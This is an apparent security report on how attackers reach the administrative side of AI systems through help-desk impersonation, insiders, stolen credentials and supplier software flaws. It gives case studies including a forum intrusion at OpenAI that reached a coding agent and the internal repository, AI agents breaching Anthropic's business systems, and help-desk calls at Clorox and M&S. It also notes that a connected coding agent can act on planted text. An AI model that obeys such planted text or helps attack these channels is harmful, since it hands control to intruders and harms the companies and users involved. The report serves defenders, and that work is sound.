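# Social engineering and insider threats against the administrative channels of AI systems

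## The operator side of an AI system and the channels that lead to it

The operator side of an AI system consists of the people, accounts and tools that can change, inspect or copy the system while it runs. Unlike a chatbot's users, someone on the operator side can rewrite the instructions behind every reply, loosen the safeguards, read what users typed, issue access keys or open a restricted model to a chosen customer. Some people at the company that trained the model can also copy it. Attackers can gain these powers without breaking any software, by talking an employee into granting a request, recruiting or becoming an employee, or logging in with somebody else's password.

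An administrative channel is any interface through which an authorised person uses operator-side powers, such as a web console, a code repository or a page for managing keys. A request channel is any route by which someone asks another person, or an automated agent, to use those powers for them, such as a help desk or an application form. Even if a company secures its console well, an attacker can gain control of it by deceiving the help desk over the phone.

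### What an operator can do that a user cannot

The developer, meaning the company that trained the model, holds all of these powers. A business that deploys someone else's model holds some of them, within limits the developer sets. It writes its own instructions, adjusts some safeguards, reads its own users' conversations and issues keys to its own staff and programs.

The instructions sit in a system prompt, the standing text an operator gives a model before any user's message. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and no message can override them. Next come system-level instructions, which only OpenAI can supply, then those of the deploying business (which OpenAI calls the "developer"), then the user's. Users may not know that the higher-ranking messages exist. Anthropic's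 *Claude's Constitution* describes a similar arrangement. A business can use the system prompt to adjust or restrict the model's default behaviour, and can extend trust to its users up to its own level.

Anthropic treats someone as an operator or a user according to their role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity they are. This matters for security because anyone who can write to the system prompt, including a thief, speaks with the business's authority. Hard limits still apply, and the model may refuse a plainly harmful instruction, but it may follow one whose harm is less obvious. Anthropic wants its model to follow unexplained instructions that a legitimate business might well have a reason to give, such as an airline's instruction not to discuss the weather.

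Some safeguards lie outside the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers of the product that the Spec does not describe. Microsoft sells access to models through its Azure cloud and lets every customer set the severity thresholds of the content filters. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or wholly off or to change the monitoring for abuse, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply.

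Access to logs also varies by role. According to Anthropic's *Claude Console roles and permissions*, a Developer or an Admin can view session traces and download files, while a Limited Developer can manage keys but can do neither. The provider's staff may also be able to read customer data. Microsoft confines human review of flagged content to authorised employees on secured workstations, and a team manager must approve each access request.

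An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service, usually at the key owner's expense. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* explains that an admin key lets a program add and remove users, change their roles and delete other keys, and that nobody can recover what the program deletes. Anthropic's equivalent interface also manages members, invitations and keys, but as of October 2025 Anthropic allowed new keys to be created only in the console, for security reasons.

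The developer keeps the power to grant access to unreleased or restricted models and to copy model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. RAND (2024), a research organisation, studied how to protect weights and pointed out that a thief who has them needs little else. Running the model costs far less than training it, and the thief might infer the model's architecture from the weights. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. A business that rents a closed model never holds its weights. One that hosts an openly published model does, but those weights are already public, so its security work concerns prompts, logs and keys.

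### Deception, insiders, credentials and intrusion

Social engineering means getting access or information by deceiving or pressuring the person or agent who controls it. Some of the definitions in the US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *social engineering* cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. The definition from NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, also covers obtaining unauthorised access. It fits operator-side attacks better, because a help-desk worker who resets a login for an impostor gives away the account without revealing any information.

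For the purposes of defence, an insider is anyone with authorised access, including a contractor, who misuses it, is careless with it or is tricked into letting someone else use it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses a broader definition that covers anyone who has or had authorised access or inside knowledge, including former staff. The security firm Intel 471, cited in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*, sorts insiders into three groups. Malicious insiders steal data or sell entry; negligent ones reuse passwords or skip the second step of a login; and manipulated ones fall for a deception. Intel 471 thinks negligence probably creates the most risk to cloud services and manipulation the next most, though the article gives no incident counts to support this.

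These categories overlap. An employee who types a password into a fake login page is both a manipulated insider and a victim of social engineering, while CISA classifies a click on a phishing link as an accident. Comparing incident statistics therefore requires checking how each source classifies incidents.

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, an API key or a session token. A session token is the data that keeps a user logged in, and whoever holds it can act as that user. Single sign-on lets one login open many services, so each credential gives access to more. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, but criminals sell kits that sit between the victim and the real login page and, as Help Net Security describes, capture the session token while the victim completes the second step. Phishing-resistant authentication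 blocks this attack by requiring a proof that works only on the genuine site.

Technical intrusion means gaining access by exploiting a flaw in software or configuration, without persuading anyone to grant it. RAND listed 38 ways to attack model weights, grouped into nine categories. Exploiting unpatched software falls under running unauthorised code, social engineering under compromising credentials, and bribery or planting a job candidate under human intelligence. Real attacks chain several of these methods together, so the terms describe steps better than whole incidents.

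### One prompt edit, from request to effect

The example company is an invented AI firm with 400 employees, 20 of whom are production administrators who can change the live system. The company has 1,000 live API keys, and its help desk receives 50 access-reset requests a week. It wants its customer assistant to stop quoting refund amounts.

1. A product manager files a ticket. An engineer judges that the ticket is genuine and that its author may ask for such a change (decision 1).
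2. The engineer writes the new wording and submits it to the code repository, where the company keeps its prompt (decision 2). Nothing forces the wording to match the ticket.
3. A colleague compares the old text with the new and approves it (decision 3). This counts as two-person approval only if the system refuses to go on without a second authorised person's consent. If staff merely expect a review, an engineer in a hurry can skip it.
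4. A deployment program, which has a credential of its own, copies the text to the live system after an administrator releases it (decision 4). Some companies automate the release, and then nobody decides at this point.
5. The application puts the new text at the head of each new conversation. No person decides anything here, and users may see no sign of the change.
6. Someone reads complaints or logs and chooses whether to keep the edit or restore the old text (decision 5).

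Attackers enter this sequence at different points. An impostor with a convincing ticket has to get past the engineer, the reviewer and the administrator. A malicious engineer begins at decision 2. Someone who has stolen the deployment program's credential can begin after decision 4, so no one checks their change until complaints arrive.

One person may be able to make the first four decisions alone if an application loads its prompt from OpenAI's platform. Businesses can store prompts there, and OpenAI's published permissions table gives write access to ordinary project members and to the organisation-level role named "reader". A repository with a review rule is safer only if people cannot bypass the rule, as someone did at xAI in 2025 with the prompt of its Grok chatbot.

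### What each channel grants

Help desks and AI support assistants, such as the one Meta uses for account support, both restore access to people who say they have lost it. A help desk can verify a requester's identity with an out-of-band check, which means confirming the request through contact details already on file, never through details the requester supplies.

Outside applicants request access through forms. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that loosens safeguards for authorised defensive security work and, with further approval, can give access to a specialised model. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their intended work and the account they will use, and a purchase does not guarantee approval. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login secret tied to a physical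 device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Police and courts have a separate route. OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. It asks civil litigants for a court name and case number, among other things. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months.

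API keys and contractor accounts look more routine. According to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, a new user-owned key has full permissions by default. Only owners can create keys for service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. OpenAI recommends giving contractors narrow roles on specific projects and no organisation-wide role. This is an example of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* also forbids subcontractors to move customer data out of the customer's systems without written approval, but a contractual ban cannot physically stop them from copying it.

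In the table, entries that name no company describe common arrangements, which a defender should replace with their own.

| Channel | What it grants | Who may ask | What proves identity | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | New password, new second factor, reopened account | Employees, contractors | Out-of-band check; at weaker desks, personal details a stranger could find | Access: yes. Data already read: no |
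| AI support assistant | Whatever account actions its tools allow | Often anyone who opens the chat | Existing login, or a code sent to the contact on file | Account change: usually. Data already read: no |
| Access and exemption forms | Restricted model, weaker filters, less monitoring | Security practitioners and organisations (OpenAI); eligible managed customers (Microsoft) | ID check and hardware passkey for individuals (Biometric Update) | Permission: yes. Output already obtained: no |
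| Legal data requests | Account details, conversation content | Government agencies, civil litigants | Court papers; in an emergency, the agency's standing and account of the danger | No |
| Key issuance | Use of the model at the owner's expense; with an admin key, control of users and keys | Members for their own keys; owners for admin and service-account keys | A logged-in console session | Key: yes. Charges, copied data and admin deletions: no |
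| Code repository | Changes to prompts, safeguard code and release settings | Engineers, contractors, connected programs | Login or access token, plus a reviewer where the system requires one | Text: yes. Replies already sent: no |
| Contractor accounts | The projects the company opens to the contractor | The contractor's sponsor inside the company | Contractor's login, often resting on checks by another employer | Account: yes. Files moved elsewhere: no |

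The last column shows that a company can take back permissions far more easily than information. Model weights are the extreme case, because closing the account used to copy them does not recover the copies. Withdrawing a permission also takes time; OpenAI tells customers to allow up to 30 minutes for a role change. A defender short of time should start with the channels through which an attacker could copy data.

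### Drawing up the list, and what people leave off it

The channels are easiest to find by working backwards from the powers. For each power, the defender lists every tool that can be used to exercise it, then every person, program and key with access to that tool. To find the request channels, the defender then asks who could give this access to someone else, or restore it to someone claiming to have lost it. For the prompt edit, these include the repository's administrators, the help desk and the model provider's support staff. The defender repeats the question for each of them, and can stop when every route ends with a named person who knows that the decision is theirs.

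Role names don't reliably show what a person can do. On OpenAI's platform a person's access is the union of all their roles, and in Anthropic's console someone with the lowest organisation-wide role can be an administrator of a single workspace. The list should therefore record what each person can do, and testing with an ordinary account will catch mistakes. Audit logs offer another check, because they can show actions taken through a route missing from the list. The events OpenAI names for its audit log include changes to keys, users, projects and settings, but not edits to stored prompts, so a company has to find out separately what records those edits.

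A coding agent connected to the repository, which is an AI program that writes and submits code, is easy to leave out of a list of channels. It needs two entries because it has access to an administrative channel and is also a request channel for anyone who can put text in front of it, for instance by filing a bug report. OpenAI's Model Spec gives such text no authority by default, but OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Official guidance may not prompt anyone to list the agent. CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026, and according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new version covers AI that deceives employees but leaves out the risk from AI agents and machine accounts.

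Other omissions are more routine. Employees connect outside applications to their work accounts, and Intel 471 recommends a central inventory of those connections. People who change jobs keep old permissions. Anthropic warns that when a company removes someone's Admin or Billing role, the billing email held by Anthropic's payment processor does not automatically change. A customer who has switched on OpenAI's audit log cannot switch it off in the settings; an owner has to ask OpenAI's support staff. That protects the log from someone with a stolen console session, but it also means the customer's defences depend partly on OpenAI's support desk.

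The example company has 20 administrators and 1,000 live keys. Its help desk handles 2,600 resets a year. If those are spread evenly across the staff, one in twenty is for an administrator, which comes to 130 a year, or two or three a week. In each of those cases, a help-desk worker who may not have production access decides who gets it.

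## How human routes compare with technical intrusion

An attacker who wants an administrator's access at the example company can try to deceive the help desk or look for a flaw in the company's software or in a product it rents from a supplier. Recent incident figures, and two intrusions at leading AI companies in 2026, suggest that the split between human and technical routes is more even than security advice often implies. Calling people the weakest link, as such advice does, would justify spending most of the budget on them.

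### Which attackers can use which routes

For a 2024 study of model weights, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff from AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system needs to withstand attackers in that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore, et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research know-how, keeps the same classes.

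| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, or an insider | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group | SL4 |
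| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a major state | SL5 |

An insider usually has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but starts with access. RAND puts both in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The experts scored each of RAND's 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely one operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. The scores are therefore judgements about what attackers could do, and they don't show how often attackers use each method.

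RAND describes social engineering as cheap and low-risk for the attacker. In 2024 criminals could rent, for $400 a month, a phishing service that defeated common forms of multi-factor authentication. A software flaw unknown to its vendor cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million on the open market. This is one reason RAND asks for phishing-resistant hardware security keys as early as SL2.

RAND also thinks companies underestimate how easily an outsider can recruit an employee. A recruiter can hide who they work for and invent a purpose that suits the employee's beliefs, so a loyal employee may help without realising it. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at SL2. At SL3, fewer people can reach the weights, sensitive actions need several people's consent, and the permitted tools make copying difficult. These measures also obstruct an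 outsider posing as an employee.

Some of RAND's experts worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people bypass the usual defences in an emergency or for legal compliance. Someone with this access may hold every relevant encryption key but work in a legal department and have little technical training. These accounts deserve attention before most others because deceiving one such person could defeat several layers of protection at once.

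The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and differed widely about human intelligence operations, though they shared a concern about insiders. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

At a May 2025 workshop for the follow-up study, 20 experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including social engineering, exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and compromised software suppliers. They were most worried about human intelligence. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about know-how, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. Model weights take up terabytes, and a console or key requires a login, so the experts' ranking does not directly apply to the operator side.

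Neither study rated individual companies. According to the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, security at the leading AI companies is roughly at SL3, with some measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run and limits how fast data can leave its network, although SL4 calls for hardware to enforce that limit. The commentary is one writer's judgement and cites no independent audit. It lists recent lapses, including an April 2026 incident in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model.

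An SL3 rating would also apply mainly to the weights. A company can guard its weights well and still leave its recruitment software or public forum much easier to break into.

### What the incident figures count

Until 2026, stolen credentials had been the most common entry route throughout the nearly 20-year history of Verizon's annual survey of data breaches, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, by phishing in 16%, by abusing credentials in 13% and by pretexting (building trust through an invented story, often over the phone) in 6%.

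Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigation firms. Its chart of entry routes leaves out errors and insider misuse, so it cannot show how insiders compare with hackers.

Verizon also found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but this category covers more than deception. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from the previous year's edition, when the total was 60%. Credential abuse accounted for 32%, social actions such as phishing for 23%, errors for 14% and interaction with malware for 7%. These add up to more than 60% because one breach can fall under several headings. Credential abuse, the largest component, can include a criminal logging in with a password from an old leak, without deceiving anyone at the victim company at the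 time.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Exploits were the most common entry route for the sixth year running, at 32% of investigations in which Mandiant could identify the route. Voice phishing came second at 11%, followed by access inherited from an earlier intruder (10%), stolen credentials (9%) and compromised websites (8%). Email phishing and malicious insiders each accounted for 6%. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired.

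The human share of Mandiant's cases depends on which categories are counted. Voice and email phishing together make up 17%, about half the share of exploits. Adding insiders and stolen credentials brings the total to 32%, the same share as exploits. In Verizon's figures, which don't include insiders, phishing and stolen credentials make up 35%, compared with 31% for exploits.

Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a much larger share of deception than Mandiant does. Social engineering began 36% of the incidents it handled between May 2024 and May 2025. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Unit 42 includes cases where criminals pushed a malicious page up the search results, which Mandiant counts as compromised websites. Adding Mandiant's whole website category to its deception total would raise that total from 17% to 25%, still well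 below 36%. The rest of the gap may come from the different dates, other differences in categories or the kinds of client each firm attracts.

Client caseloads also include only incidents that the victim notices and seeks help with, so they may miss a quiet insider or an impostor whom the help desk turns away. Because the figures count successes but not attempts, they can't show whether an average phone call is more likely to work than an average exploit. None of the figures isolates AI companies. Mandiant's nearest category, high technology, made up 17% of its investigations.

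The three sources establish that neither route is rare. They also suggest that attacks by phone deserve more attention than they used to get. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. In the phishing simulations that Verizon examined, the median success rate was 40% higher by voice or text message than by email.

### OpenAI, July 2026

Hacktron, a security company, spent several months in 2026 looking for flaws at leading AI companies. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how the Hacktron team got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code. The team had studied OpenAI's systems earlier and thought that control of the forum might give them access to other services, because people could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts.

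The forum ran on Discourse, a product from another company. On 23 July the team began to examine how Discourse handled uploaded images and found that it passed one type of file to an outside software library. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to inspect the installed copy of the library. The model found that it lacked security fixes the library's developers had already made. By early morning UTC on 25 July, the team could run its own code on the forum's server and had administrative access.

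The team reported this to OpenAI a few hours later and then tested how far the access went. A mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on let them take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee's account gave them access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was already connected to the company's main internal repository. They used it to open a harmless pull request (a proposed change to the code). They stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, roughly 14 hours after the first report.

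OpenAI's employees only had to log in to their company's forum. Nobody there had to believe a false story or approve a request. The team did not try to get its change accepted, so the test does not show whether a reviewer would have caught a malicious one. Reading the code would not have required a reviewer. rootxharsh and colleagues believe they could also have reached other services that employees had connected, such as Slack and email.

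The whole sequence took less than 72 hours and, according to the news site Infobae, less than $3,000 of AI usage. That time and budget are closest to RAND's second class, a lone professional with up to $10,000, but this was a team of specialists who had prepared for months. Hacktron sells security services and has an interest in a dramatic story, but OpenAI fixed the problem and paid a $6,500 reward, which supports the central finding.

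OpenAI added that its reward programme excluded testing of the forum, which Discourse hosted, and that it had paid only for the flaw on its own side. A company may have good contractual reasons for such an exclusion, but it still needs another way to test the supplier's system, since an attacker will ignore the exclusion.

### Anthropic, October 2026

Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-based hacking and defence to the US government and to companies, broke into Anthropic's business systems in October. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, and that its AI agents then found a way in through flaws in other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to Infobae, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages, some of which concerned Anthropic's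 most advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems and exposed contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It had seen no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

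Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's implications for national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum. A frightening report helps Cathedral sell its services, and Anthropic had reason to play the matter down because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post* and thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

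Both sides accept that the agents got in and read internal business data, so defenders can learn from the incident without resolving what is still disputed. Anthropic's monitoring worked at least in part, but the agents had already read salaries and transcripts. When an attacker works at machine speed, an alert gives little protection unless a person or an automated system quickly closes the account.

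The contrast between failed humans and successful agents is less clear than it looks, because the comparison was not controlled and the agents may have built on what the researchers learned in the preceding days. Still, the result shows that a few days of failed attempts by skilled people no longer give much assurance that a system is secure.

Both intrusions began in a supplier's software. At SL3, RAND expects a company's suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. The intrusions are therefore evidence against a general SL3 rating for these companies, but they provide little evidence about the security of the weights, which neither intruder reached.

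### What each route costs

The table compares the two intrusions with a help-desk deception and with a worker placed inside the company. The help-desk details come from several Unit 42 cases. The time figure for placed workers is the median before discovery, taken from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a public summary of Mandiant's findings.

| Route | Money | Time | Skill | Traces | What the attacker reached |
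|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a help desk (Unit 42) | Mostly the caller's labour | Several days of calls in one case; in another, under 40 minutes from entry to control of the network | Research on an employee and a convincing live conversation | Call record, reset log, login from an unfamiliar place or device | Over 350 GB of data in one case |
| North Korean IT workers (Google Cloud) | No typical figure | 122 days before discovery | Passing a hiring process | Activity under a valid account, which looks like ordinary work | Whatever the job allows |
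| OpenAI's forum (rootxharsh and colleagues) | Under $3,000 of AI usage (Infobae), plus labour | Under 72 hours, after months of research | Professional security researchers | Activity on the forum server, employee logins, a pull request | Employee accounts and the internal repository |
| Anthropic's business software (TechRadar) | No published figure | Under 12 hours of agent work, after a few days of failed attempts | Professional team running its own agents | Enough for monitoring to flag some of it | Sales, human-resources and IT systems |

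The $3,000 figure covers only AI usage, and labour probably cost more. If three researchers each worked ten hours a day for three days at $100 an hour, their 90 hours would cost $9,000, bringing the total to about $12,000. Each month that one researcher spent preparing would add $16,000. At the same rate, an impostor who spent 20 hours studying an employee and calling the help desk would have used $2,000 of labour.

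Criminal groups reportedly pay callers up to $1,000 for each successful help-desk call. The figure is unconfirmed, so a defender should not base a budget on it. Even if correct, it covers only the caller's fee, not the organiser's research or the work that follows the credential reset.

On these assumptions, the phone call is much cheaper for an attack on one company. The comparison changes when an attacker has many targets, because a flaw in a widely used program can give access to many companies, which spreads the cost of finding it. Hacktron later traced the same image library through products from Slack, Meta and GitHub. An impostor has to learn each new company's procedures and find an employee there to imitate, although AI is reducing that work too.

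The traces an attack leaves matter as much as its price. In one of Unit 42's cases, an impostor spent several days learning a help desk's procedures before obtaining a reset. The company flagged the login within minutes because it came from an unexpected place. An employee who misuses their own account gives no such signal, which helps to explain the 122 days, compared with Mandiant's median of 14 across all its cases.

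### Are people the weakest link?

One argument that human routes are easier than technical intrusion is that an attacker needs so little. The experts in RAND's follow-up thought that even an amateur could succeed with social engineering. An attacker who persuades the help desk to reset an account can get around an expensive login system. Unit 42 found that 66% of the social engineering attacks it handled targeted privileged accounts. Mandiant ranks exploits first among the ways attackers get in, but still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures".

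However, exploits now lead both broad rankings, and they are becoming faster to produce. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a working exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Meanwhile, Verizon found that the median time to fix a critical flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days, and that organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If these figures are typical, an attacker can have a working exploit for about six weeks before the usual victim finishes fixing the flaw.

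It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. CPO Magazine reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on AI, though they expect newer models to make matters worse. They also found that criminals mostly used AI to build malware around well-known techniques. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. But both sets of data end in 2025, before the intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are weak evidence about what attackers could do by late 2026.

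AI lowers the cost of both exploits and deception, so cheaper exploits do not by themselves make deception less attractive. Unit 42 has already seen criminals clone executives' voices for phone scams and use AI to write replies during a live conversation. How attractive deception remains depends on which cost is falling faster. The incident figures cannot settle this because they leave out attackers' spending and failed attempts.

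The phrase "weakest link" also conflates two different failures. A worker who follows a weak procedure and resets an account for an impostor has done what the company asked. A server left unpatched for 43 days is equally the result of people's decisions, though nobody deceived them. In both cases the remedy is usually a better process or a technical limit. Unit 42 advises companies to stop treating staff education as their main defence against social engineering.

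The claim therefore no longer holds as a ranking of entry routes, but it is still a fair warning about request channels, where a software update cannot remove the need for someone to judge whether a caller is genuine.

### Attacks that combine the routes

Many attacks are neither purely human nor purely technical. At OpenAI, intruders used a software flaw to take control of a forum, then used a mistake in the login system to take control of employees' accounts. They reached the code through an employee's coding agent. From that point, they had the same powers as someone who had stolen the employee's login by phone.

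The order can also be reversed. In a campaign that Mandiant tracked in 2025, callers persuaded employees to authorise a doctored version of a legitimate business application, which gave the criminals access to company data. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, one of RAND's examples, attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although a fix had existed for more than two years. They recorded the employee's password and used it to open sensitive company material.

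Different criminals may also carry out different steps of an attack. Mandiant found cases in which one group broke in and handed the access to another within 30 seconds, so a minor alert on an ordinary employee's machine can be the only warning of a serious attack. An investigator who sees only the second group's work may record the way in as an earlier compromise or a valid login, without learning whether the first step was a phone call or an exploit.

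These chains tend to converge, which is useful when deciding how to divide effort. Suppose, using invented figures, that the example company faces a 10% chance each year of a serious breach that starts with deception, a 10% chance of one that starts with a software flaw and a 2% chance of one by a malicious insider. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one serious breach in a given year is 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98), or about 20.6%.

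- If the company eliminates every software flaw and does nothing else, the chance falls to 11.8%.
- If it halves the risks from deception and from software flaws, the chance falls to 11.6%.
- If it leaves all the entry points as they are but stops half of all intruders at a later step, the chance falls to 10.7%.

A company cannot eliminate every software flaw, but it may be able to halve two risks. The third option does best because it works against all three kinds of attacker. It means reducing what any one account or connected agent can do, requiring a second person to approve dangerous changes, and closing suspicious accounts quickly. A company with little money should start there. It can then split the rest of its budget between faster patching, including of suppliers' products, and better checks on the request channels, and adjust the split as it learns from its own tests which fails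 more often.

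## Checking identity when someone asks the help desk to restore access

A login system checks whether a person has the right password, phone or hardware key. Account recovery is for people who have lost these, so the help desk has to verify their identity with other evidence. If that evidence is easy to fake, a strong login makes little difference. A phishing-resistant key stops a criminal who has copied a password, but it gives no protection once a help-desk worker registers the criminal's own key on the account.

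An impostor who gets the help desk to reset an account may add a second device to it, and may be able to use that device to get back in after the owner changes the password. The owner may not notice the new device, whereas an owner locked out by a changed password will probably complain. At an AI company with single sign-on, the impostor could use one such device to open both the prompt repository and the page for managing keys.

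### From research to a new device

Help-desk impersonation usually begins with research on an employee. Unit 42's investigators found criminals building profiles of employees from sites such as LinkedIn. In the case that ended with the theft of 350 GB of data, the caller passed the help desk's identity checks using leaked and public details. Some impostors also study the help desk's procedures.

An impostor calls the help desk posing as a locked-out employee, gives an ordinary reason such as travel, and gets a new password or second factor. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes a campaign that Okta, a maker of login systems, had tracked since August 2025. After the reset, the criminals enrolled their own authenticator, such as an app or a phone number, or changed the account's security questions. They then opened payroll software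 and changed the employee's bank details. Other groups use the first account to find a colleague with more access and repeat the call in that person's name.

A company can't see an attacker's research, but its login system can record the reset and the enrolment of a new device. An employee who has lost a phone will also enrol a new device soon after a reset, so this sequence alone is weak evidence of an attack. It warrants an immediate alert if the login also comes from an anonymising network, as some did in the campaign Okta reported.

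Unit 42 found that attackers used voice or callback techniques in 23% of the social engineering attacks it handled, and impersonated the victim's own staff in 45%.

### Clorox, August 2023

The fullest public account of such calls comes from a lawsuit that Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, an IT services company. Cognizant had run Clorox's help desk for more than a decade. The suit concerns a 2023 intrusion, and Clorox supplied transcripts of the calls. The account below is Clorox's version, as reported in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

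Since January 2023, Clorox's procedure had required help-desk staff to send callers to a self-service verification tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, staff had to ask callers for their MyID username and their manager's name. According to CPO Magazine, Clorox claims that Cognizant marked the staff as "educated" on the procedure in its notes that February.

On 11 August a criminal called Clorox's help desk and asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account. The help desk worker asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the caller replied, in a transcript quoted by Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). The worker reset both the network and Okta passwords, then reset the second login step when the caller said it wasn't working. In further calls that day,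 the help desk reset the second step and the Okta credentials again and changed the phone number that received login codes by text. The help desk never verified the caller's identity or sent the emails that should have told the employee and their manager about the resets.

The intruder used this account to gather information about Clorox and chose a second employee to target, who worked in IT security. The intruder called twice more and obtained resets for that person's account, which had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intruder within three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand.

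Clorox says it lost $380 million, including $49 million for repairs and investigation, and that most of the rest was lost business. Clorox has recovered $100 million from insurers. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the case proceed.

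If Clorox's account is right, the help desk staff ignored the procedure. But following it might not have been enough, because an impostor who has researched an employee may well know the manager's name and guess the username. Automatic controls would have depended less on the help desk staff. The login system could have emailed the employee after the first reset and blocked further changes to an account that had six in one day.

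### Marks and Spencer, April 2025

Much less is public about the attack on Marks and Spencer (M&S), a British retailer. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the intruders got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" that involved a third party (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they posed as a particular person and had that person's details, rather than just asking for a new password.

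Norman's account of how the attackers got in does not mention a help desk. King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* says the attackers seem to have persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset the password of an administrator-level account. Neither source explains what the support staff asked or which check failed.

M&S discovered the intruders on 19 April and shut down many of its own systems to contain them. It took no online orders for more than six weeks and expected to recover up to half of its losses, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). M&S estimated the lost profit at £300 million before any recoveries. It had tripled its security staff to 80 over the previous two or three years, but Norman pointed out that 50,000 people used its systems and an attacker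 needed to get lucky with only one of them.

None of these accounts describes an impostor reaching an AI developer through its help desk. Clorox and M&S are not AI companies, Diallo names education, manufacturing, retail and healthcare among the industries in Okta's campaign, and Unit 42 does not name its clients. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it has never happened, since a victim may not reveal how an intruder obtained a reset. An AI developer's help desk does the same job, often with the same login products, so the same method should work there. The losses might be different, because Clorox and M&S mostly lost business while their systems were down, whereas an AI developer could also lose information that it can never take back.

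### Can staff hear a cloned voice?

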